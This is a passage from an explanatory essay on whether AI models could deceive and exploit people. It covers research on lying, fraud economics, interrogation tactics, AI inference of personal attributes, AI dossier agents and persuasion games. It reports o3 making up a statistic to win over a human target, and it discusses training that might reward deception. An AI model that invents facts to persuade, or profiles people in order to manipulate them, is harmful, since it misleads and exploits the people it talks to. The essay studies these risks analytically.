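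The instructions also limit what these results show. A student who imagines a competitor's tactics is focusing on that person's most hostile thoughts, and might react differently after imagining the competitor's worries about a sick child. Rivalry can also encourage dishonesty by itself. In *Whatever it takes to win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) found that people facing rivals were more willing to use deception and unethical negotiating tactics. Kilduff and Galinsky worked on both papers, so the research teams were not independent. Pierce and colleagues counted lies but did not test whether perspective-takers lied more convincingly, so their work is evidence only about motive.

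Empathy seems to restrain dishonesty more than perspective-taking does. In two studies, Cohen (2010), *Moral Emotions and Unethical Bargaining*, examined how personality relates to disapproval of dishonest bargaining. More empathic people disapproved more of misrepresenting facts, gathering information improperly, faking emotions to manipulate an opponent, and undermining opponents through the people around them. A habit of perspective-taking was not linked to disapproval of these tactics. People prone to guilt disapproved more of false promises, and empathy made no difference once Cohen took guilt into account. Cohen suggests that a false promise is a private matter, since others may never find out, whereas the other tactics have visible victims.

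Both studies were correlational and measured what people approve of, which is not always what they do. Still, their results make it unlikely that understanding an opponent does much to stop someone from lying to them.

### Teaching three-year-olds to lie

Perspective-taking is easier to study in people who have not yet learned it. Most children under four do not understand that someone else can believe something false, so it doesn't occur to them that they could make someone do so. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested whether teaching children about beliefs would lead them to deceive.

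The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes a game in which children had to win ten sweets to keep a sticker they had chosen. The child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so a child who told the truth always lost. The researchers selected 42 children aged about three who had told the truth all ten times, and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training, given in six sessions on alternate days.

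One group of children learned about beliefs. A child might guess that a pencil box held pencils, find something else inside, and then say what a person who hadn't looked would expect. The other group practised reasoning about numbers and physical things. Afterwards, the children trained on beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

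This is the cleanest evidence that theory of mind gives children the skill to lie. All the children had the same reason to lie, because the game rewarded it, and only their understanding of beliefs differed. However, the comparison group learned to lie more over six consecutive days of retesting, though it stayed behind, so repeatedly losing sweets may teach children to lie too. The result is also less dramatic because the lie was very simple. A child had to realise that the experimenter could be wrong, but did not have to know anything about this experimenter in particular.

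Adults already have the basic theory of mind needed to lie, and being better at it may matter less beyond that point. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. That is about 5% of the variation in lying, which leaves room for other influences such as temptation, upbringing and self-control.

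The same skill can also help children tell kind lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 9- and 10-year-olds a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. They selected 66 children who had bluntly told the truth. About half spent four weekly sessions discussing stories in which characters misunderstand, persuade or bluff each other, including what one character could say to change another's mind. The rest discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the last session, the first group was more likely to lie to spare the giver's feelings, but the difference had disappeared six months later. The paper also cites a training study in which increasing children's empathy did not lead to more kind lies. A child can therefore care about the giver and still blurt out the truth because they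 don't foresee how it will sound.

Psychologists have studied how children argue as well as how they lie. Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) had children aged 3 to 8 persuade a puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth, and those with better theory of mind produced more arguments. Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Nimble negotiators*, studied unscripted conversations with 167 children aged 3 to 12, including deaf and autistic children, who often develop theory of mind later. In every group, older children used more arguments that were rich in information.

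Other studies of persuasion in childhood have found no systematic link with theory of mind, and the studies that did find one have a measurement problem. Researchers commonly score a child's persuasiveness by how varied the arguments are or how well they suit the listener. A child who considers the listener's mind will score well almost by definition, whether or not the listener gives in. When the listener is a puppet scripted to keep refusing broccoli until the task ends, researchers cannot tell which arguments would have persuaded a real person.

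### Machiavellians and psychopaths

Popular accounts often describe habitual manipulators as unusually good at working out what others think and feel, which might be expected if that skill made people better at exploiting others. Psychologists use the term Machiavellian for one such personality, which combines a cynical view of others with a readiness to manipulate them. Questionnaires measure it with statements about flattery, trust and whether honesty is worthwhile.

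The evidence that manipulative people are unusually good at understanding others is poor. Paal and Bereczkei (2007) tested adults with stories that required them to track what several characters thought, and found no correlation between their scores and Machiavellianism. Blötner, Steinmayr and Bergold (2021) pooled many such studies in *Malicious Mind Readers?* and found that Machiavellian people tended to be slightly worse than others at understanding people, and more clearly lacked shared feeling. The experiments on psychopathy described earlier suggest only that mind-reading is less impaired than feeling, not that it is better than normal.

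These tests are narrow. Working out what a character in a story believes, or naming the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes, is a different skill from guessing which excuse a landlord will accept. Successful swindlers may also be hard to recruit for psychology studies. But the simplest reading is that manipulators differ from other people mostly in what they are willing to do. Ordinary fraud requires only an ordinary ability to infer what others think and feel, which most people have but don't use to defraud anyone.

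### The interrogator who seemed to know everything

Interrogation is a better example of skill, because the person being questioned is trying to withhold information. Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War and became known for learning a great deal from them without violence. His method started from the prisoner's point of view. A prisoner would probably plan to say little, try to work out what the interrogator wanted so he could withhold it, and see no point in hiding what the Germans already knew.

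Scharff arranged the conversation to defeat each of these plans. He was friendly and rarely pressed for answers. He told long, detailed stories from his files, so that prisoners came to believe he knew nearly everything. When he wanted a fact, he stated a guess and let the prisoner confirm or correct it. When a prisoner revealed something new, he acted as if he already knew it. In one well-known case, he remarked to an American pilot that a shortage of chemicals must be why some American tracer bullets left white smoke instead of red. The pilot corrected him, explaining that the white smoke warned a pilot that he was running out of ammunition.

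Psychologists led by Pär Anders Granhag turned this approach into a set of testable tactics. In *The Scharff-Technique*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Montecinos (2014) gave 60 people information about a fictional terrorist attack and told them to reveal neither too much nor too little of it in an interview. Interviewers used either Scharff's tactics or a mixture of open and direct questions. People who faced Scharff's tactics gave away more new information, and more precise information. They also underestimated how much they had revealed, while the others overestimated it.

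The second finding is more worrying for social engineering. If a bank customer gives a stranger her security answers but thinks she only confirmed what the caller already knew, she has no reason to ring the bank.

But these participants were playing a role, with no comrades to betray, and the experiment tested the tactics as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It was also only an indirect test of perspective-taking. Scharff and the researchers had already worked out how a reluctant source tends to think and based the tactics on that, so the interviewers didn't need to do it for each person. Much of the technique would work unchanged on anybody. The interrogator does need a file of true details tailored to the source, in order to seem to know everything, but that comes from research rather than from imagining the source's point of view.

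### How fraudsters study their victims

In romance fraud, an offender pretends to be in love with someone in order to take their money. *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) describes a common sequence, based on interviews with victims. A person who wants a partner comes across an attractive false profile. The offender spends weeks or months winning their trust through constant messages and exchanged confidences, and may test them with a small request, such as a gift. The offender then claims to face a crisis that requires a larger sum, such as a hospital bill or a problem at customs. Further crises follow for as long as the victim keeps paying. Some offenders return later in a new role, such as police who can recover the money for a fee.

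Courtship helps the offender research the victim. A widow who writes every evening about her late husband, her pension and her quarrel with her son tells the offender what she misses, what she can pay and who might intervene. The offender learns her perspective by asking her instead of imagining it, as in the experiment with couples, but the affection behind the questions is fake.

The *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), a report for an American foundation for investor education, examined undercover recordings of fraudulent investment sales calls. Callers asked people about their lives and then tailored the pitch to the answers. A caller might emphasize security to someone worried about leaving nothing to the grandchildren, or offer someone proud of past successes an opportunity for experienced investors. The report also found that victims of investment fraud did better than non-victims on questions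 about financial knowledge, which is evidence against the idea that fraud works only on the naive.

None of this evidence measures how much tailoring helps. Victims give their accounts after learning that they were defrauded, and recordings show what callers did but not how well a standard pitch would have worked on the same people. Offenders might ask about a victim's grandchildren because tailoring works, or because any friendly small talk keeps people on the line.

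Fraud does not always require perspective-taking. The senders of Nigerian letters don't need to understand individual victims, because gullible people select themselves by replying. But Herley's arithmetic also shows why studying a victim becomes worthwhile after that reply. Perhaps one person in 10,000 in the general population would pay, compared with one in 20 among those who answer a ridiculous email.

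Suppose that each victim who pays brings in $1,000 and that getting to know someone costs an extra $30 of the fraudster's time. Among people who reply, the effort is profitable if it raises the share who pay from 5% to more than 8%. In the general population, tripling the share from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 would bring in only 20 cents more per person, so the fraudster would lose an average of $29.80 on each. It therefore makes sense for an offender to write to strangers without researching them and study only those who answer. Romance fraud works in much the same way, in that offenders post a false profile that anyone can see and have long conversations with the few who respond.

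On this account, labour costs have protected most people from fraudsters who get to know them well. That protection weakens if software can hold the conversations cheaply. If the extra cost were ten cents instead of $30, the same tripling would more than pay for itself even in the general population, so an offender could afford to study people who had never answered a letter.

### What carries over to AI

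In these cases, a deceiver needs to represent what someone falsely believes or could come to believe, collect true details about them, and ask questions that they answer willingly. None of this requires anything unique to people, and a program might do it all without feeling anything. It might not need all of these abilities, since *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's model o3 was more persuasive than humans, without evidence that it could plan around a target's hidden beliefs.

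The motive carries over less directly to chatbots. People in the chocolate-chip and fishing experiments behaved worse because they had something to lose to others they distrusted. A chatbot has no such stake unless someone assigns it one. An operator running a fraud can write the motive into the instructions, and the model then needs no suspicion or greed of its own.

Training can unintentionally give a model a motive to deceive. The three-year-olds in Ding's study were honest through ten losing rounds, but the game kept rewarding lies until those who understood how to lie did so. A company creates a similar incentive if it rewards a sales model for completed purchases without checking what the model told customers. A model trained on human writing might also copy the pattern that Pierce and colleagues found, and deceive more after considering the view of someone described as a competitor.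 Their points game would be an easy way to test this, since its other player was already simulated.

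## What AI models can work out about a person

An AI system can learn about someone from what they write, from earlier conversations that a product has saved, and from what an agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser) looks up. A stranger can read someone's public posts, but normally only the company that runs an assistant has months of that person's private conversations with it.

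The second premise is that AI models can infer things about the person they are dealing with. The evidence is strong for facts such as age, job and home town, but much weaker for what the person wants or fears, which would be more useful to someone trying to influence them.

### What writing gives away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how language models infer personal attributes, such as age, income and location, from text. Privacy researchers had until then worried mainly about models repeating personal data from their training, but a model can infer these attributes without having memorized anything about the person. Suppose someone complains on a forum that the trams were packed again, that their knees hurt on the stadium stairs, and that they will retire before they finish paying the mortgage. They haven't given an age or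 a city, but the trams and the stadium help narrow down the city, and the knees and the mortgage suggest someone around sixty. A model learns which details tend to go together by training on a vast number of posts, including many by people who did state their age or city.

This explains why anonymising the text gave little protection in Staab and colleagues' tests. Software can remove names and addresses, but clues such as the trams and the knees remain. Training models to behave well did not prevent these inferences either. The paper also explored chatbots that draw out personal information through harmless-looking questions, much as a romance fraudster does.

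By 2026, models could often name an anonymous writer as well as describe one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could match pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person, using only what people had written or what others had written about them. In the best case, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. If 1,000 accounts had a match to find, it would correctly link 680 and make about 76 wrong links. With the same 90% of proposed matches correct, the best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

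Those tests gave the system a fixed set of candidates. Results varied more on the open internet. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a model correctly identified 9 of 125 people from profiles that the AI company Anthropic had provided. That is only 7%, but anything those nine people said anonymously is now linked to their names and to everything else that can be found under those names.

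Language models can also infer personality traits from social media activity, and they do better when they see a person's interactions with others as well as their posts. Researchers usually score these inferences against personality questionnaires, so a high score means that the model agrees with how people describe themselves. If a vain man describes himself as modest, a model that correctly judges him to be vain is marked wrong.

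### The estimate inside a chatbot

A chatbot may infer things about its user without stating them. Asking it what it has inferred doesn't help much, because language models are unreliable at explaining how they arrived at an answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead examined a chatbot's internal representations in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. LLaMa2Chat-13B, the openly available model in this study, has 5,120 numbers in each list. The researchers added an unfinished sentence to the end of a conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to estimate the chance that the user belonged to some group, such as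 adolescents:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is a list of 5,120 weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. For example, a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for adolescents and low for everyone else. A probe this simple couldn't work out a person's age from raw text, so if it can identify adolescents from the activations, the model has probably already done most of the inference.

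The best probes were right 98% of the time about age, 94% about gender, 96% about education and 97% about socioeconomic class, on conversations that were not in their training data. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes on activations at the end of the user's own message, without the unfinished sentence, and these were still right 91% to 96% of the time. This suggests that the model forms these estimates even when the unfinished sentence doesn't prompt it to.

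A more serious problem is that the users were not real. The researchers could not find suitable conversations labelled with people's age and class, so they had language models write them, telling a model, for instance, to play a male user and make sure the conversation reflected his gender. The probes learned to recognise how a language model portrays a man. GPT-4's guesses matched the assigned gender in 93% of the conversations, but this may only show that the two models share a stereotype. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a user's education unless the conversation stated it, yet the education probe was 96% accurate. The probe may have been detecting quirks in how the models wrote each role, which real people would not reproduce.

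Chen and colleagues initially included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

Even wrong estimates could affect how a chatbot treats someone. To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with a particular group while it was answering. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with the estimate pushed toward, say, an older adult and once toward an adolescent. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

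In one case, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set its estimate of the user's class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. The estimate, which the user never saw, had changed a factual claim that a poorer traveller would have had no particular reason to doubt.

This experiment pushed the model hard toward opposite extremes, so it doesn't show how much the estimate affects an ordinary conversation. The probes that were best at reading an attribute were worse at changing the answers, succeeding on 80% to 93% of questions. The estimate that is easiest to read may therefore not be exactly the one that drives the answer. This is a problem for TalkTuner, the dashboard Chen and colleagues built to let people see and correct what a chatbot assumes about them. LLaMa2Chat is also an old model, but the 2026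 work on belief self-distillation described earlier found a similar link between a model's beliefs about its user and its answers.

### Guessing what someone is hiding

People's writing tends to reveal their age and class, whether or not they want it to. Their intentions and feelings are easier to hide, and someone who suspects a trick may lie about them.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on two years of research with more than 80,000 participants. One test was a guessing game with 5,060 conversations, in which the targets were told either to answer truthfully or to lie. According to news coverage, people were 53% accurate and the best of 35 models was about 57% accurate. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after fine-tuning (further training on a particular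 task).

If each guess was between two equally likely answers, people barely beat chance and the best ready-made model did only a little better. In the earlier example with two messages and two types of target, a sender who was right 57% of the time gained at most 0.6 percentage points over the generic message, while one who was right 74% gained 3.65. So fine-tuning could turn a nearly worthless guess into a useful one. The improvement also suggests that targets gave away more than people or ready-made models detected. But a fine-tuned model may partly have learned how people tend to lie in this game, and a bank customer with real money at stake may lie differently.

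The only test of hidden feelings with a much higher score comes from a blogger. *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026) used 319 usable statements from a university database, in which 80 people described someone they liked and someone they disliked, talking about each person once honestly and once while pretending to feel the opposite. Given enough text, a language model could tell how the speaker really felt up to 94% of the time.

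The figure is striking, but it is a maximum, and the task was unusually simple, with only two possible feelings and half of the statements false by design. The database dates from 2017, so some of it may have been in the models' training data. Liking or disliking an acquaintance is also a settled attitude, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can tell that the person it is talking to is frightened or lonely at that moment, which is what a fraudster would want to know. Still, the speakers were trying to hide what they felt. People who confide in a chatbot usually aren't, so their feelings may be easier to read.

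### What the product remembers

When an assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian, the product has saved some text outside the model and gives it to the model again when it seems relevant. The model itself does not learn from a conversation just by having it.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, describes how an agent accumulates information about its user. The agent chooses its next search or page using the user's request, the conversation history, its memory of earlier tasks and what it has just read online. A single request reveals what someone wants at that moment, but over many requests the stored history comes to include the user's attributes, interests and preferences. The paper examines a further risk, that websites can infer some of this private information by tracking the agent's choices. For example, if an agent skips every hotel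 without step-free access, the booking site may infer that the traveller uses a wheelchair.

An assistant's memory of past conversations is probably the most valuable source for a manipulator, because it consists largely of what people said about themselves when they had good reason to be honest. Someone who spends a year asking an assistant about a rash, a custody dispute and an overdraft has volunteered details about their health, family and finances.

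Long-term memory can also mislead an AI product. People ask about a friend's divorce or a character in their novel, and a product that records these as facts about the user will be wrong. Stored facts may also become outdated. A stored mistake comes back whenever the product retrieves it, whereas a model that guesses from scratch in every conversation might guess differently next time.

Outsiders can't ordinarily read these records and have to find the information elsewhere, so for now the risk comes mostly from whoever runs the product or breaks into the account.

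### Looking someone up

For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates a person and writes a dossier. It starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. It then collects scattered information, compares it and tests its own hypotheses with almost no help from an operator, according to Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026). The agent used only sources that anyone can query, some of them commercial, and had no access to closed government or company systems. The researchers have not released the agent.

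The agent and three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, had to answer 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. After about four hours, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78% and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had been able to answer.

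Seven people is a small sample, and the rules favoured the agent because the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would. That restriction matters less for fraud, because a fraudster choosing among thousands of strangers would not do those things either.

In a larger test, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at a cost of about $100 each. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and rated it gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprises was 11. They estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something similar, which would cost roughly $2,200 at the investigators'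 rates.

The agent found some things that the volunteers believed nobody could find. It exposed an affair by putting together the dates of one person's relationships. It worked out a home address that the person living there thought was not recorded anywhere online, and it discovered that another volunteer's father had disappeared years before, which most of that person's friends did not know. More than a quarter of the volunteers thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

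Volunteers are well placed to judge whether a dossier about them is true, but not to estimate how long an investigator would take to compile it. They may also differ from other people. Someone with a secret to protect would probably not sign up, and the agent would find less about someone with little information online.

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier, despite the accuracy rating of 8.2. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. Even a low error rate makes at least one mistake almost certain in a long document. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim.

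In one dossier, the agent found a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and mistook the cat for the volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements. Of the false statements the researchers assessed, 13% could have done major harm.

These errors would matter a great deal to an employer who used a dossier to decide whom to hire, and even more to the applicant, but less to a fraudster, who needs only a few true details and can choose the ones with the best support. Scharff got his files on prisoners from the German air force, but a caller who wants to seem as well informed to a bank customer could now get a dossier on that customer for less than an investigator charges for two hours.

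Planting false information doesn't seem to be an easy defence. One volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper and changed details such as a birth year and home town on social media. The agent noted in its dossier that the person appeared to be deliberately obscuring the record. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to raise the cost of the investigation by 5%.

At these prices, a fraudster would lose money by looking everybody up. In the earlier example, where each victim pays $1,000, spending $16 on someone is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of payment by more than 1.6 percentage points. That is plausible for people who have already replied to a scam, but in the general population the chance would have to rise more than a hundredfold. However, the cost of running models is falling, and a fraudster can manage with fewer than 78% of the answers about someone's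 life. A much shorter search might find a useful detail, such as a grandchild's name.

### Facts about a person, and what would move them

If an agent correctly reports that a woman is 71 and widowed, lives in Leeds and has a son in Canada, a caller still doesn't know whether she would respond to a plea from her son, a warning about her savings or a friendly voice, or hang up on all of them. Age and class are useful to the caller only as far as they predict which approach would work, and two widows on the same street may have little in common.

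Few of these studies test whether a model knows how to change a person's mind. Lermen and colleagues measured whether their system could identify people, and Chen and colleagues measured whether a model had assigned them to a demographic group. The questions for the investigators concerned family, relationships and location, and an agent could answer them all correctly without knowing what would persuade the person. When Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 accurate profiles, its messages were no more persuasive than without them.

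Attempts to predict people's views more directly have been disappointing so far. Researchers have built "digital twins", models set up to answer questions as a particular person would. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study which found that these twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they imitate. Even a twin that matched a man's views perfectly, including his opposition to a new bypass, might not show which argument would change his mind.

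Some facts can be used against a person without any insight into how that person thinks. Someone who has hidden an affair for years will almost certainly want to keep it hidden, and any blackmailer can work that out. Someone making threats doesn't need such insight to use a home address either. These are cases of coercion rather than persuasion, and an agent that can only find facts is enough for them. Persuading someone to trust a stranger or change their vote depends more on the particular person, so a system would have to use what it knows about them to work out what to say next.

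## Whether models plan around what a person believes and wants

The third premise is that AI models use what they infer about a person when they choose what to write. They might not, just as a salesman can know that a customer worries about her pension and still give her the same pitch as everyone else. Chen and colleagues showed that changing a chatbot's estimate of its user can change its answers, but that could happen without planning. To exploit someone, a model would usually have to work out which message will lead that person to a particular choice.

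### Why false-belief stories are weak evidence

Researchers first looked for theory of mind in language models using stories written to test children. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone then moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that she can believe something false. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed such tests, though nobody had trained them to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that other researchers quickly contested the strong form of this claim. Small changes to the stories made models much less accurate, which suggests they had partly learned what such stories look like.

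In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that a model could answer every question about Sally correctly without having planning theory of mind, the ability to choose what to say or do for its effect on someone's beliefs. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without any notion of what Sally believes. The stories also require the model only to observe and make a prediction.

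Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the stories with a game. Two players run by the same model each have a profession, and they must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If one is a nurse and the other a gardener, and only the nurse knows both professions, the nurse should pick the gardening word, because the gardener has no reason to pick the medical one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got this right nearly every time, while most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of such games, mostly because the better-informed player overlooked the other's ignorance. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. It had also written the word lists, so its high scores may partly reflect agreement with its own choices.

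### One game of MindGames

Moore and colleagues designed a game called MindGames to test planning directly. A persuader has to talk a target into choosing one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. Learning two of those four would lead the target to choose the persuader's favourite, and learning the other two would lead it to choose a different proposal.

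In one game with these rules, a school is choosing a lunch menu. The target cares equally about a bigger school budget, more choice for students and better animal welfare. Each improvement adds one point and each harm subtracts one. The persuader wants menu A.

| Menu | What the target knows | What the target lacks | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
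| A | No effect on budget or welfare | More choice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on budget | More choice, better welfare | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | More choice, no effect on welfare | Smaller budget | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader reveals that A offers more choice and that C shrinks the budget, the target will prefer A. Either fact alone would only produce a tie, which leaves the target with C. Revealing all four facts would make B the best option. The persuader therefore has to reveal two facts and withhold the other two, and persuading a target with different values would require different facts.

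In the first experiments, the target was a simple program called a rational bot. It truthfully answers questions about what it knows and wants, but never volunteers information. It changes its choice only when new facts make another proposal better by its own values, so flattery and rhetoric have no effect on it.

In the REVEALED condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, and can win with one well-chosen message. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader has to ask about these and judge when it has learned enough before choosing which facts to reveal.

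Revealing facts at random rarely works. Suppose a persuader makes six random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed. The chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)⁶, or 22%. If the persuader avoids them, the chance of including both helpful facts is 1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶, or 34%. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 7.5%, and any other number of picks gives a lower rate.

### Good with a profile, poor at getting one

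In 2026, Moore and colleagues reported tests of human persuaders and o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Both tried to persuade a bot, people playing a role with assigned values, and people with their own views.

| Target | Persuader | Success, HIDDEN | Success, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
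| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

The results against the bot come from about 200 games in each condition. When o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted, it won about three times as often as people did. When o3 had to find this out for itself, it did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. People did no better when they could see this information, perhaps because they found it hard to keep track of so many facts either way.

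In the HIDDEN games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, close to the two they needed. o3 asked 4.7 questions but revealed 5.3 facts. So o3 didn't wait for the answers before making its case. In one published game, it spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and increase public trust, then learned that the target disliked both. Questions are much less useful at that point because a persuader can't take back a fact it has already revealed.

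The 2025 study had found a similar weakness in an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, which revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions to see what would help. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences made little difference. Showing it an example of a well-played game raised its success rate in the HIDDEN condition to 60%, and making it choose on every turn between asking and telling raised it to 80%, about the same as its 78% in the REVEALED condition.

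With only 20 games per version, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvement is large. It suggests that o1-preview could already use the answers and that its main problem was not asking for them. The weaker models, GPT-4o and two Llama models, asked more questions under the new instructions but won no more often, and they had won 20% or less of the REVEALED games. Getting information out of someone and using it are therefore separate skills.

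The bot may also make the weakness look larger than it is. Most people tell a chatbot what they want without being asked, and models learn mostly from conversations between people who are trying to be understood. A partner that gives stock replies and volunteers nothing may resemble a suspicious bank customer more than a typical user.

### Persuading people without asking them anything

When persuading people, o3 no longer did badly in the HIDDEN condition, although it asked even fewer questions. It asked 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game when people were playing a role, and asked 0.6 questions and revealed 5.1 facts when they had their own views. Human persuaders asked 1.6 and 1.3 questions in these two settings and revealed 1.9 and 2.6 facts. Since o3 asked only about one question every two games, it did little to find out what a particular person believed.

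Moore and colleagues checked how the bot would have responded to the information in each conversation. In the HIDDEN role-play games, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person, so neither was winning by finding the two right facts.

Some of the difference comes from games in which two proposals looked equally good. The bot then kept its first choice, while a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. Judged by the values they had been assigned, the role-players did as well as the bot would have in 81% of games, better in 19%, and almost never worse. As in the petrol station negotiation, persuasion often led to an outcome that suited both sides, so these success rates don't measure exploitation.

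People with their own views could also change what they cared about, or believe things that weren't in the game. One target told o3 that ocean health mattered most to them. o3 replied that the turbines in its favoured proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. The game specified only whether each proposal would improve, harm or not affect the health of marine ecosystems, so o3 had made up the figure. It needed no special insight to choose that lie, because the target had just told it what they cared about.

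Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have won by supplying so much information, but their own data give this little support. The number of facts revealed did not predict success in either experiment with human targets once they accounted for other differences. In the role-play games, longer messages were associated with less success, although message length was not randomised. It remains unclear what made o3 persuasive.

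The results with human targets come from far fewer games than those with the bot. The researchers excluded unfinished games and every game in which the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not fit the target's values. This left 184 of 413 role-play games and 146 of 422 games with people's own views. The 94% in the table is 17 wins in 18 games, after the researchers excluded 65 other completed games. The 43% beside it is 10 wins in 23.

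These exclusions matter most for the claim that a profile helps o3 persuade real people. The difference between 43% and 94% is statistically significant, but not when the excluded games are included (p = 0.127). The finding that a profile helped o3 more than it helped people is also not significant with those games included, or after correcting for testing seven hypotheses at once. In the role-play games, being shown what the target believed and wanted made no significant difference to o3's results.

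The finding that o3 persuades better than people when both have the profile is more robust. In the role-play games, it remains significant both after the correction and when the excluded games are included. In the games that used people's own views, it narrowly misses significance after the correction (p = 0.051) but is clearly significant when the excluded games are included. Both o3 and people also did much better than random disclosure without a profile.

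### Planning when nothing is hidden

If models are good at using what they know about someone, they should also do well at planning tasks that give them everything they need. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this without persuasive talk in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave a model a simulated building and a list of beliefs that the building's occupants had to end up with. The model could send people in and out of rooms, move objects and change the objects' settings.

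Suppose the model's goal is to make a hotel guest believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The model can put the clock in the cupboard while the guest is watching, send the guest out and then remove the clock. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as giving one guest a false belief about where another thinks the clock is, or required several beliefs at once.

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions, which allows a direct comparison between answering and planning. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly 84% of the time but brought about the required beliefs only 34% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 81% and 36%. These gaps are the clearest evidence that a model can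 answer questions about false beliefs correctly without being able to plan with them.

The gap had disappeared with GPT-5, which scored 77% on the questions and 80% on the planning. It completed 74 tasks despite answering at least one of the corresponding questions wrong, so a story test could now underestimate a model's ability to plan as well as overestimate it.

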